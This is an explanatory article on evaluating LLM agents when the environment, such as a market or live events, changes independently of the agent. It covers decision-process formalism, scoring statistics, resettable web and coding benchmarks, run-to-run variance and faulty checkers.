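# Evaluating LLM agents in environments that evolve independently of the agent

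## Agents, environments and scores

An LLM agent is a large language model connected by a program to something it can act on, such as a web browser, a shop's database or a brokerage account. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots. A chatbot only replies to the person typing, while an agent also acts on external systems and adapts to what comes back from them. To evaluate an agent, testers give it a task and score what it does. Most tests use copies of websites, desktop computers or code repositories, which change only when the agent acts on them and which testers can restore afterwards. Testing is different when the environment includes share prices, news or other people's messages, which keep changing whatever the agent does.

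### Changing a delivery address

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in an invented online shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Patel lives at 445 Maple Drive, but her account and her two open orders list the house number as 443. The agent has to correct all three and, if the jigsaw puzzle she ordered has not yet shipped, exchange it for an easier one.

The *environment* is everything the agent observes and acts on, which here is the shop's database and the customer. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction. The environment's *state* is its complete condition at one moment: every account, every order and the conversation so far. The agent sees only part of the state through *observations*, such as the customer's latest message or the order record it just looked up. An *action* is anything the agent can do in response: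 look up a record, change a record or send a message. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next.

A language model only produces text, so another program, the *scaffold*, has to turn that text into actions. The scaffold gives the model the latest observation and a list of available commands, extracts the command from the model's output, executes it and passes back the result. The agent is the model and the scaffold together, and the same model may well score higher in a better scaffold.

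Yao and colleagues describe a conversation in which the agent ran on GPT-4o. The agent asked the customer for an email address to confirm her identity. She could not remember which one she had used, so it accepted her name and postcode instead. It then looked up her account and both orders, all of which had the wrong number in the address. The customer mentioned only the order with the jigsaw. The agent offered to correct that order and the account, and made both changes after she agreed. It left the wrong address on the other order, which included a garden hose and a set of dumbbells.

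An *episode* runs from the customer's first message to her last, and a *run* is one agent's complete pass through it. When the episode ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct version that the test's designers prepared. The run scores 1 if the two are identical and the agent has told the customer any facts the task required. Otherwise it scores 0. Mei Patel's agent therefore gets no credit for the two records it corrected. The check can also be too lenient. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that changes a record without asking permission breaks the shop's rules but can still score 1.

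### Dividing $10,000 among shares

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and must decide once a day how to divide it between shares and cash. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tests 21 language models on a task like this, using the same scaffold for every model and shares in fifteen large US companies. The agent observes its holdings, the latest prices and recent news. Its action is a list of the percentages to hold in each company's shares and in cash, which must add up to 100.

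Suppose the agent has $10,000. On Monday it puts 60% into a stock that costs $100 a share and keeps the rest in cash, so it owns 60 shares and has $4,000 left. On Tuesday the stock costs $102 a share, so the portfolio is worth 60 × $102 + $4,000 = $10,120.

The agent did not move the price. It would have found the same $102 on Tuesday had it kept all its money in cash. In the shop, a wrong house number stays wrong until the agent corrects it, and even the simulated customer speaks only in reply to the agent. The trading environment thus has an exogenous part, the prices and news, which goes its own way, and an endogenous part, the holdings, which the agent's actions change. (Yu and colleagues assume that the agent trades too little to affect the price of a share like Nvidia's.)

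In the shop, testers can check the database within moments of the conversation ending, and no later event will change the result. The trader's $120 is much weaker evidence of whether Monday's decision was good, because careful purchases sometimes lose money by Tuesday and reckless ones sometimes make it.

Testers can reload the shop's original database and repeat the same task as often as they like. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs on the same task was only about 25%, which single runs would not have revealed. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Testers can't run an agent through the same live day eight times. They can replay recorded prices later, but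 by then the model's training data may include what happened that day.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) copied websites onto their own machines for *WebArena*, a test of web agents, partly because live pages change unpredictably, which makes comparisons between agents tested at different times unreliable.

### The Markov decision process

Both tasks fit the same mathematical description, the *Markov decision process*, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T and a reward R. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the environment is in state sₜ, the agent takes action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability

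T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The vertical bar means "given". Only the present state and the action appear to its right because the process is Markov, a term named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. This means that once the present state and the action are known, the earlier history adds no information about the next state. The shop's database has this property by construction, since the record after an edit depends only on the record before it and the edit. A market has it only if the state includes everything that affects tomorrow's prices, including other traders' plans, and nobody can write down such a state.

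The agent doesn't see the state itself in either task, so the usual model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations O and a rule Ω that produces the observation oₜ from the state sₜ. One observation is seldom enough for a good decision, so the agent chooses aₜ based on everything it has seen and done so far (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). This is why a scaffold normally keeps a record of earlier observations for the model to read. A *policy* is any rule for choosing aₜ from this history.

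Zhou and colleagues describe their websites in this notation, and Yu and colleagues describe the stock market in nearly the same symbols. The similarity is a little misleading, because the difference between the two environments is entirely in T. On the copied websites, T is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The shop's database is also deterministic, but its customer is random, since a language model samples her replies and may word them differently each time. In the trading task, T includes the rule by which the market moves, which no tester knows or controls, and the agent's action affects only its own portfolio.

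Some newer tests vary part of the environment independently of the agent, but only between episodes. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), for example, the agent's tools come in different versions, but each episode uses one version from beginning to end.

### Four scores

The *success rate* is the average of the 0-or-1 rewards over a set of tasks. The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 117 of their 812 web tasks, a success rate of 14.41%.

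In forecasting tests, the agent gives the probability of an event, and the usual measure is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the cut happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so an agent that averages above 0.25 would have done better to answer 50% every time.

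Squaring the difference rewards honesty. If an event has true probability q and the agent forecasts p, the score it can expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term vanishes when p equals q, so moving the forecast up or down from there cannot improve the average score. The second term remains whatever the agent does. A forecaster who assigns 70% to an event whose true probability is 70% still averages a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

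For a trading agent, the simplest measure is the *cumulative return*, the gain or loss over the whole test as a fraction of the starting value. In Yu and colleagues' test of 21 models, which covered 50 trading days between August and October 2025, GPT-4.1 earned the highest return on US shares, 6.25%. Over the same period it lost 33.69% on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. A return measures performance in one market over one *window*, the period during which the testers keep score.

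A return also leaves out how much risk the agent took. The *Sharpe ratio* takes the average return, subtracts the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) and divides by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they vary. An agent that averages 9% a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. An agent with the same average and a standard deviation of 20% has a ratio of 0.25. The ratio depends on the time unit because average return grows in proportion to time, while standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Multiplying a daily ratio by about 16, the square root of the 252 trading days in a year, converts it to a yearly one.

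### How far to trust a score

A fair coin tossed 100 times will usually not give exactly 50 heads. The *standard error* puts a size on that sort of accident: it estimates how far an observed average typically falls from the average that unlimited tosses would give. For results that are either 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

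where p is now the observed share of successes and n the number of tosses. Suppose that a coin gives 56 heads in 100. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 46% to 66%. If many people each tossed the coin 100 times and worked out their own interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the coin's true rate. Since 50% lies comfortably inside this one, 56 heads is poor evidence of a crooked coin. More tosses help, though slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many.

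If an agent passes or fails each task independently, the standard error of its success rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 14.41% success rate on 812 web tasks therefore has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 12.0% to 16.8%. For Brier scores and daily returns, the more general formula is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √n.

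Both versions assume that results are independent, but results on test questions often are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The web tasks probably have a milder version of this problem, because their writers produced the 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates, so 1.2 points is likely too small. A portfolio probably has it too, because the same piece of news can make fifteen shares fall together.

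Published rankings often ignore all this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. That comparison used fixed questions, so anyone could repeat it.

People who evaluate agents usually restore the environment, repeat the run, check the answer immediately, and treat each task as an independent trial. These practices may not all be valid when the environment changes independently of the agent.

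## What it means for an environment to evolve independently of the agent

When an agent clicks a link on a copied website, the program behind the site determines which page comes next. The agent can therefore try a link, go back and try another, and some web agents search through many possible clicks this way before committing to one. A trader who buys a share on Monday can't return to Monday and choose again after seeing Tuesday's price. Yu and colleagues designed *LiveTradeBench* around this contrast. They argue that web and computer tests are predictable and controllable, while a market runs by itself and the agent's actions change only its portfolio.

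### The market and the portfolio

At step t, let pₜ be the prices, cₜ the news and other context, qₜ the agent's holdings, including cash, and aₜ the percentages it chooses. The market then moves:

(pₜ, cₜ) → (pₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁).

Yu and colleagues give no formula for the arrow, because the real market supplies the next prices. The portfolio follows two equations:

vₜ₊₁ = qₜ · pₜ₊₁

qₜ₊₁ = vₜ₊₁ aₜ / pₜ₊₁.

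The first multiplies each holding by its new price and adds up the results to get the portfolio's new value v. The second divides that value according to the agent's percentages and converts each amount into a number of shares.

In the earlier example, a rise in the share price to $102 left the agent with a portfolio worth $10,120. If it has asked for half in shares and half in cash, it ends up with $5,060 in cash and 5,060 / 102, or about 49.6, shares. (The equations leave out trading fees, so rebalancing costs nothing.)

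The new prices appear in both portfolio equations, but neither the holdings nor the action appears in the rule for the market, so the agent does not affect the market.

### A state in two parts

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, had already worked out a general version of this split. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state into an endogenous part e and an exogenous part x. The part x is exogenous if the transition rule factorises as

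P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a),

where the prime marks the next step. For the trader, x is the prices and news, and e is the holdings. The first factor contains neither the action a nor the holdings e. Leaving out a alone would not be enough. If holdings affected prices, the agent could still move the market by changing its holdings first.

One example is a mobile phone network whose operator adjusts the settings to keep the number of customers with slow connections low. This number also depends heavily on how many customers are using the network and where, so a bad setting can look good when few customers are using it. News, special events and traffic accidents all affect how many customers turn up and where.

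Suppose that the reward is a sum of two terms, r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a), so that the action affects only the second. Dietterich and colleagues prove that the highest total reward an agent can expect then splits in the same way:

V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x).

The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent picks the action that maximises the total reward. r_exo(x) is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. One step earlier, the expected future value of V_exo is also the same for every action, because x′ does not depend on a. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so a policy that is best for the endogenous reward is also best for the total. The policy may still need x as an input, because V_end depends on it.

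Share trading fits this pattern if one measures the agent against a fixed fund. If $10,000 in the fund gains $100 on a day when the agent gains $120, the $100 is exogenous because the agent's decisions don't affect it, and the remaining $20 is endogenous.

Subtracting the exogenous reward often makes it easier to estimate how good a policy is, but not always. If Bₓ is the total exogenous reward and Bₑ the total endogenous reward, it reduces the noise only when

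Var(Bₓ) > −2 Cov(Bₓ, Bₑ).

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. An agent that keeps all its money in cash does not meet the condition. Its real gain is zero every day, so it has no noise. Relative to the fund, however, it loses $100 one day and gains $80 the next, only because the fund moved.

### Whether the exogenous part can affect the score

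A hiker on a forest trail can see birds overhead. The birds fly independently of the hiker, and they make no difference to the walk. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, reserve the word "exogenous" for things like the birds. In their definition, the exogenous part affects neither the reward nor the endogenous part:

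P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, a), with reward R(e, a).

This definition suits its purpose, which is to learn a task quickly when most of what the agent observes is irrelevant. But under it, share prices count as endogenous, along with the holdings, because they determine what the portfolio is worth, even though no small trader can move them.

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) takes a position in between. In its model, the two parts evolve separately, but both can affect the reward, which in its example is how much a person walks. In *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019) let the exogenous part affect both the reward and the endogenous part, and they don't require the reward to split into an exogenous and an endogenous term. Their household robot can ignore the weather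 when it does the laundry but not when it mows the lawn, although the weather is exogenous in both tasks.

Ignoring an exogenous part that does matter can be costly, as Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out. It can also make good decisions hard to recognise. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, imagine a sailor who must choose between two routes before learning which way the wind will blow:

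| Wind | Probability | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is far better on average. But the west wind blows on 51% of trips, and route 1 is slightly faster on those, so a tester who only counted which sailor arrived first would tend to prefer route 1.

For tests of trading and forecasting, the broader definition is more useful. It treats as exogenous whatever the agent's actions do not affect, even if it affects everything else. This suits a trading test because prices have to affect the score.

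Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use this broader definition and add one assumption, that the agent already knows how the endogenous part works. A trader knows, for instance, that buying ten shares adds ten to its holdings. They then ask how much *regret* an algorithm accumulates, meaning the total reward it misses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. Let there be X possible exogenous states, E endogenous states and A actions, and let the algorithm practise for K episodes of H steps each. Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, a standard algorithm has regret of at most about

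H² √(X · E · A · K),

while theirs has at most about

H² √(X · K).

In one of their tasks, an agent has to sell up to 100 shares in a day. There are 101 possible inventory levels and 101 possible actions, so the second bound is smaller by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101.

The saving arises because the agent doesn't need to experiment to learn how prices behave. It sees the same prices whatever it does, so it can work out from one sequence what every other choice would have earned. However, no algorithm can avoid the exogenous part. Maran and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an environment of this kind where regret grows at least as fast as √(X · K). These bounds apply to algorithms that learn over many episodes, whereas a language model that trades for 50 days gets only one episode.

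### Four distinctions behind one word

Researchers who test agents call many different environments "dynamic" or "evolving". *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) uses these terms for games that continue while the model is reasoning. *EvoArena* (2026) uses them for changes to workflows, code repositories and users' preferences. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses them for tools that developers add, reorganise or withdraw between versions of an environment. Yu and colleagues contrast markets with environments that are "discrete and deterministic", a distinction that concerns predictability as well as independence.

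An environment can be exogenous or endogenous, and deterministic or random. It can pause until the agent acts or run asynchronously, and it can stay fixed or be revised between runs. None of these properties determines the others.

An email that a tester schedules to arrive in a simulated inbox at 10:15 is exogenous, because it arrives whatever the agent does. It is also deterministic, because it arrives at the same time with the same words in every run. The simulated phone that Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built for *Gaia2* receives messages of this kind. If the tester instead schedules the email for three minutes after the agent sends a message, it is endogenous, because an agent that sends nothing never receives it.

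An environment can be random without evolving independently of the agent. In the dice game Pig, a player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the numbers, but loses the turn's points if they roll a 1. The rolls are random, but the score changes only when the player rolls.

But suppose somebody rolls the die a thousand times before the game and writes the results on a hidden list, and each of the player's rolls uncovers the next number. The game is the same for the player, but all the randomness is now in a list that the player cannot affect. Wan and colleagues prove that any decision process with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be rewritten this way, by drawing in advance what would happen after every action in every state and treating the complete set of draws as exogenous. The number of possible sets is usually enormous. With only 10 states and 2 actions, there can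 be 10²⁰, even before counting the rewards. The split between what is exogenous and what is not therefore depends partly on how one describes the state. The practical question is whether the agent's actions affect a particular quantity, such as the score or a share price.

The third distinction is whether the environment waits for the agent. A waiting environment does not change until the agent chooses an action, whereas an asynchronous one keeps changing while the agent thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents both as short programs with the same transition rule. The waiting program waits for an action, applies the rule and repeats. The asynchronous program applies the rule at regular intervals, using a blank action if the agent has not finished thinking. If the interval is long enough for the agent to always finish in time, the two programs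 behave identically. A market where the agent decides once a day is close to this case, since a few minutes of thought make little difference.

Schneider and colleagues use the games Frogger and Snake. In Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road. Even if the game waits for every move, the cars advance one step each time, wherever the frog goes, so the traffic is exogenous even though the environment waits. In an ordinary game of Snake, the player's own snake keeps crawling while the player hesitates, so most of that environment is asynchronous and endogenous.

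The last distinction is whether the environment stays the same from one run to the next. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) studies servers that provide agents with tools and change between versions, and contrasts them with "static" tests such as the copied websites of *WebArena*. For example, a command an agent used last month may now have a different name. During any single run, though, the tools can stay the same and respond only to the agent. Recorded share prices, by contrast, move regardless of what the agent does but are identical in every run.

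### Hard cases

When an agent forecasts an election, its searches change what it observes but not who wins. A search for recent polls, for example, returns different pages from a search for campaign spending. In POMDP notation, the observation rule Ω depends on the agent's action, but the election's transition rule does not. Froger and colleagues similarly distinguish "read" actions, which only look something up, from "write" actions, which change the environment. Their agents can take any number of read actions without penalty.

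Choosing what to observe can still matter a great deal. Wan and colleagues describe a shop deciding how much stock to order. If it stocks 10 umbrellas and 14 people want one, the shopkeeper sees 10 sales and an empty shelf, and can't tell how many people left without an umbrella. Demand is exogenous, but a larger order would have revealed more of it. To measure how much this information helps, they compare an algorithm that always sees demand afterwards with one that never does. The lowest achievable regret is about √r times as large without the information, where r is the number of independent ways in which the exogenous part affects the environment. For example, it is about five times as large when r is 25.

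Although the market evolves independently of the agent, the agent's sequence of observations does not, because it includes the agent's portfolio. Yu and colleagues write that actions adjust the portfolio "rather than directly determining future observations". This is true of prices but not of holdings, which their own equations include in every observation. Two agents that start with the same cash and read the same news may receive different inputs on the second day, because one now owns 60 shares and the other owns none.

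A big enough trade moves the price. Yu and colleagues' assumption that this won't happen is safe for Nvidia shares and probably less safe for a contract on Polymarket with few buyers. Maran and colleagues adopt a solution that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2001. They leave the price exogenous and charge the agent for its influence through the reward. Selling n shares in an interval of length τ costs

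ε|n| + (η / τ) n²,

where ε and η are constants. Selling 200 shares rather than 100 doubles the first term, which represents ordinary fees, and quadruples the second, which represents the price falling as the agent sells. This works for a predictable effect of the agent's own trades. If other traders notice the selling and change their plans, their plans belong in the endogenous part. Price impact also causes trouble when testers replay old prices, since the record contains no response to the new agent's trades.

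Other agents may or may not act independently of the agent under test. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind *Gaia2*, treats them as part of that agent's environment. For example, an agent might sell mugs in a simulated marketplace where a rival program sells similar ones. The rival's prices are exogenous if they follow a list that the tester wrote in advance, but endogenous if the rival always charges 5% less than the agent. The number of customers who visit may be exogenous in both cases.

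In a simulator, the tester can check which parts of the marketplace are endogenous by running it twice with the same random numbers and changing only the agent's prices. Anything else that changes is endogenous, provided that the rivals and the customers each draw from a separate sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, an extra draw by a rival could change which random numbers the customers get, and so change their behavior. Nobody can run this test on a live market, because it can't be repeated.

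Finally, a forecast can influence its own outcome. If a well-known forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The outcome is then endogenous, and the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. In the extreme case, people believe the forecast so completely that the true probability q always equals the forecast p. The expected score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), then reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%. All these forecasts are accurate, but the agent gets the best score, zero, by announcing that the bank will certainly fail or certainly survive. Testers can avoid this by keeping forecasts secret until the outcome is known.

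### Degrees of independence

Usually only part of an environment evolves independently of the agent, and often that part does so only approximately. Sinclair and colleagues say that cloud computing customers' requests are independent of the operator's decisions "to a first-order approximation". Where the operator places one customer's program has no direct effect on the next request, although a badly run service would presumably lose customers eventually. Maran and colleagues treat the water flowing into a reservoir as exogenous, but add that evaporation can depend on the water level, which the operator controls. Their assumption holds if the reservoir has nearly vertical walls and loses little water to evaporation.

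Dietterich and colleagues build this tolerance into their method for finding exogenous variables in data. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another and is zero if the two are independent. Given the present value of the exogenous part, they measure the mutual information between a variable's next value and the combination of the agent's action and the endogenous state. If it is below a small threshold, the variable counts as exogenous.

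Data may not be able to establish exact independence. Efroni and colleagues note that showing whether a variable is exogenous can take an impractical amount of data when an action affects it only slightly. Suppose an agent's trades raise a share price by an average of 0.01% a day, while other causes move it with a daily standard deviation of 2%. For the effect to reach 1.96 standard errors, the tester would need (1.96 × 2 / 0.01)² ≈ 154,000 trading days, or roughly 600 years. An effect this small would hardly alter the agent's score, so testers can usually ignore it.

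The table applies the four distinctions to the main kinds of test.

| Test | Exogenous part | Endogenous part | Random? | Clock runs while the agent thinks? | Same in the next run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied websites | None | Pages and records | No | No | Yes |
| Invented shop with a simulated customer | None | Orders, accounts, customer's replies | Only the replies | No | Yes, except the replies |
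| Tools that change between versions | None during a run | Records the tools edit | Varies | Usually not | No |
| Simulated phone with scheduled messages | Messages set for a fixed time | Calendar, sent messages, replies to the agent | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated marketplace with reacting rivals | Perhaps customer demand | Stock, rivals' prices | Usually | Varies | Only if the agent acts the same way and the random numbers match |
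| Replayed share prices | Prices and news | Holdings | No, the record is fixed | Usually not | Yes |
| Live share trading with small sums | Prices and news, very nearly | Holdings | Yes | Yes, but daily decisions leave plenty of time | No |
| Live forecasting with secret forecasts | The events | The agent's notes and search results | Yes | Yes, but deadlines are usually distant | No |

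## Web, desktop and software tasks that can be reset

Testers can reset a copied website, a desktop or a code repository to the state the last agent started from. Even so, two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently, and researchers have measured how often and why.

### Three tasks, step by step

In one *WebArena* task, the agent must post a question on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, asking whether a visitor needs a car in New York City. Zhou and colleagues store each site as a *Docker image*, a package containing the site's program, its database and everything else it needs to run. The tester starts a *container*, a running copy of the image, and opens a browser with a forum member already logged in. The agent receives the instruction and a text outline of the page, in which every button and link has a number. It replies with commands such as "click [1582]".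 The agent may do anything the forum member could, including deleting posts. Zhou and colleagues limited the agent to 30 steps in their experiments.

When the agent stops, a program finds the newest post on the site. It checks that the post's address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York forum, and that the text contains "a car in NYC". A post saying that nobody needs a car in NYC would also pass. The tester then deletes the container and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

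*OSWorld*, from 2024, extends the idea to a whole desktop computer. Its 369 tasks run on a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software, as Zhu and colleagues describe. Suppose the task is to add a row of totals to a spreadsheet. The tester restores a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the entire machine, and a configuration file lists the preparations, such as opening the spreadsheet. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can change any file or setting. Afterwards, a short task-specific program fetches the spreadsheet and compares it with the expected result. An agent that also emptied the documents folder would probably still pass, because the program checks only the spreadsheet, though restoring the snapshot undoes all the agent's changes.

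*SWE-bench*, from 2023, uses the code repositories of real software projects. Each task starts with an issue, such as a bug report, and the code as it stood before the developers resolved the issue. The agent reads and edits the files in a container and produces a *patch*, a list of changed lines. The tester applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs two groups of tests. *EvoArena*, which includes tasks in the same format, defines both groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether the agent broke something else. The agent succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

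Early agents did badly on these tests. Zhou and colleagues' best agent completed about 14% of the web tasks, while five computer science students completed 78% of a sample. On *SWE-bench*, the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By early 2026, Devstral-2, an open-weight model in a very simple scaffold, resolved an average of 63.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as a human-screened subset of the original, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

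Researchers have repaired or replaced the other tests too. WebArena-Verified has audited tasks and answers, deterministic checkers and version-controlled data, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld* also has a "Verified" version and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Terminal-Bench is a newer family of command-line tasks. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page. Terminal-Bench 2.1, from May 2026, no longer had any task that every agent failed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since dropped the "saturated" tasks, which had become too easy to separate the best agents.

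### What resetting makes possible

Testers can repeat a task if they can reset it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with three models each run in two scaffolds at two settings, ten times per task in each combination.

Suppose an agent solves a task in c of m runs, and someone picks k of those runs at random. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance that all k succeeded is

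C(c, k) / C(m, k),

and the chance that at least one succeeded is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

*pass^k* is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over all tasks, and *pass@k* is the average chance that at least one does. If an agent solves a task in six of ten runs, the chance that two runs picked at random from the ten both succeeded is 15/45, or 33%, and the chance that at least one did is 1 − 6/45, or 87%.

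The two measures can be far apart. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five. A programmer who can check each patch and discard the bad ones may care most about the 52.9%. For an agent that issues refunds unattended, the share of tasks it gets right every time matters more.

Resetting also lets a program search for a good sequence of actions. The program restores the website, repeats the first few clicks and then tries a different one. With three options at each of five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences, so at a minute per reset, the resets alone would take about four hours. On a virtual machine, the program can instead save a snapshot halfway through the task and branch from there. An agent that succeeds by searching this way may do worse in a real shop, where it can't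 undo an order by resetting the site.

Tasks that can be reset produce scores within minutes, and testers can try a new model on a task from 2023, though the model may have seen the solution in training. Testers can also repair a bad task and run the agents again. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, fixed them and compared the scores of 19 agents before and after. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means they are identical.

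### How deterministic the tests are

The copied websites are deterministic, but the score also depends on the model, the computer it works on and the program that checks the result.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, or fragment of text, and normally draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that output varies between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Over ten runs in one scaffold, Qwen3-32B resolved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how the server groups requests, can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The agent then reads its own output and acts on it, so a small difference grows. Runs often diverged within the first few percent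 of their tokens.

In each of the twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many published improvements are no larger than this. Lowering the temperature can make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler scaffold when the temperature was lowered.

An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model went from 0.10 to 0.70 on the same task, so which model scored higher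 depended on the run.

The computer's memory and processing power also affect results. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when these amounts were enforced as strict limits, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, often because a container briefly exceeded its memory limit. With no limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

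Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Allowing up to three times the recommended amounts prevented many crashes but didn't significantly raise the success rate, since most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. The limit therefore changes which approach the test rewards. On *SWE-bench*, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when many people use them, but did not measure this.

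Software tests can be *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. For example, a test with a time limit may fail only when the computer is busy. *EvoArena* therefore uses pass-to-pass tests that gave stable results. Tests can also be wrong. In the online shops that Li and colleagues generated, faulty tests caused about half of the unit test failures.

Finally, a reset only helps if testers perform it. Zhou and colleagues note that many web tasks only involve looking things up, so testers can skip the reset after them. But if testers skip it after an agent has placed an order, the next agent to count the customer's orders will get the wrong number. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that changes left over from earlier runs can affect *WebArena* results in this way.

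### Faulty checkers

Rerunning a task does not reveal a faulty checker, because the checker may reject the same correct answer every time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

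| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and settings on the virtual machine | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
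| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

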